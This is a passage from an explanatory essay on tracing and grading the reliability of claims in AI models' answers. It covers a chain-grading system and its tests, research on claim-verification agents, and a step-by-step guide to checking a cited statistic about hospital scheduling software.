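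Raja applies this to the sources, programs and language models that handle a claim. A chain gets the grade of its least reliable step, and a chain with a missing step can't be graded better than weak. An independent chain can raise the grade. The system also checks the claim itself against the information it already has, because a reliable chain can still pass on a false claim.

In the hospital example, the chain runs from the clinic's count through the press release and a news article to the assistant's answer. Even with a careful reporter and an excellent model, the answer's grade can't be higher than the count's. The other four articles can't raise it either, because all five chains pass through the same release. Hadith scholars used the word *madār* for a person through whom apparently separate chains all passed.

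Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, adding errors to simulate programs of different quality. The system identified one program, which corrupted 15% of claims, as unreliable, and blocked the claims that had passed through that program when the program had the lowest grade. But the system never graded the worst program, which corrupted 18%. Raja says this was because too few claims had passed through that program in the data used for grading. That is surprising, because the experiment assigned programs to claims at random.

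The system's caution also made it nearly useless in this test. None of the claims it approved were corrupted, but it approved only 4.8% of all claims. Its content checker could not evaluate most ordinary sentences, so the system held them for human review. A better checker might approve many more, but Raja's results don't show how many errors would then get through.

The system also needs a reliable way to recognize independent chains. It checks whether two chains share a program, model family or original source. In one test it accepted all 603 pairs of matching statements as corroboration, 500 of them between English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia. Raja acknowledges that editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. In many of these 500 pairs, one statement may therefore have been derived from the other, and the chain record evidently didn't go back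 far enough to show it.

### Does requiring varied sources help?

A developer could instead require an assistant to cite several different sources. If "different" means different websites, the hospital answer already meets this requirement, since its five articles are on five sites. The developer would have to require sources with different origins, and the problem of tracing those origins would remain.

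Even independent sources can make an answer worse if the assistant gives them all equal weight. Suppose one source is right 80% of the time, and the assistant adds two others that are each right 60% of the time. If it goes with the majority, it will be right only 74% of the time. An assistant with accurate estimates of each source's reliability would side with the best source even when the other two both disagreed with it, and would still be right 80% of the time. The weaker sources would affect only how confident it should be.

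The experimental evidence is indirect. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 406 claims in molecular biology. The model agreed with expert databases on 60.3% of the claims when given one abstract chosen by experts, but on only 52.2% when given five abstracts from a search engine. This shows that more documents can be worse than one good one. It doesn't show that variety is harmful, because the search engine didn't select for variety and the experts' abstract was probably better than most of the five.

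Keeping better notes seems more promising. Ai and colleagues built an agent that records each relevant fact, the paper it came from, and whether it supports or opposes the claim. On the two sets of biology claims, its verdicts matched the databases 80% and 78% of the time. An agent with the same model and search tools that kept the papers in its working text scored 78% and 70%. The gap was much larger on claims about atomic nuclei (52% against 18%), but the note-taking agent did slightly worse on a set about gene regulation. Its notes identify each fact's paper but not where the paper's evidence originated, so two papers from the same trial would still need to be linked.

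### Checking one cited claim

A reader can trace an important claim without special software. Suppose the assistant cites the five news articles for its statement that scheduling software cuts waiting times by about 40%, and the hospital manager wants to check that statement.

1. **Open the citations.** She opens all five links and finds the sentence in each article that supports the claim. All of them contain the 40%, but two add that it comes from a single clinic, which the assistant left out. If an article hadn't contained the figure, she would have crossed it off the list.

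2. **Follow each citation to its origin.** Two articles credit the company's press release. Two more contain the same quotation from the company's director, and a search for that quotation brings up the release. The fifth credits nobody, but it appeared a day after the release and gives the same figure for the same clinic. The release says that the company counted waiting times there for one month. She should check that the origin contains evidence and that it concerns the same thing as the claim. Here there was a count, but one clinic can't show what happens in hospitals generally.

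3. **Group the citations by origin.** All five go into one group. If she couldn't trace an article, she should put it with the others that give the same figure, unless it contains reporting of its own, such as waiting times from another hospital. This may undervalue an independent article, but that mistake would only cost her some more searching. Treating a copy as independent could cost the hospital the price of the software.

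4. **Apply the removal test.** She crosses out the clinic's count and everything that relies on it. No citations remain, so the 40% depends on a single source. So does the broader claim that the software reduces waiting times at all.

5. **Search for contrary evidence.** She searches for independent evaluations and for hospitals that stopped using the software. Ordinary words such as "appointment scheduling" and "waiting times" are better than the product's name or a phrase from the release, which would mostly bring up more copies. If she uses an assistant, she should leave the 40% out of her question, because some models look for less counter-evidence when the user suggests an answer.

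Suppose this search turns up a trial at another hospital, where waiting times fell by 10%. She traces it the same way and repeats the removal test, which the 40% figure still fails. She could then note that the company reported a 40% fall at one clinic over one month, while a trial elsewhere found a 10% fall.

If she had found nothing, that would have been only weak evidence for the company's figure, since perhaps nobody else had measured it. She would then have had to ask the company for its data or try the software herself.

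Tracing claims takes much longer than reading the answer, so in a long report it makes most sense for the few claims that would change her decision. She also can't be certain she has found every connection between the sources. Before counting the trial as independent, for example, she should read how the researchers measured waiting times, in case the company supplied the data.
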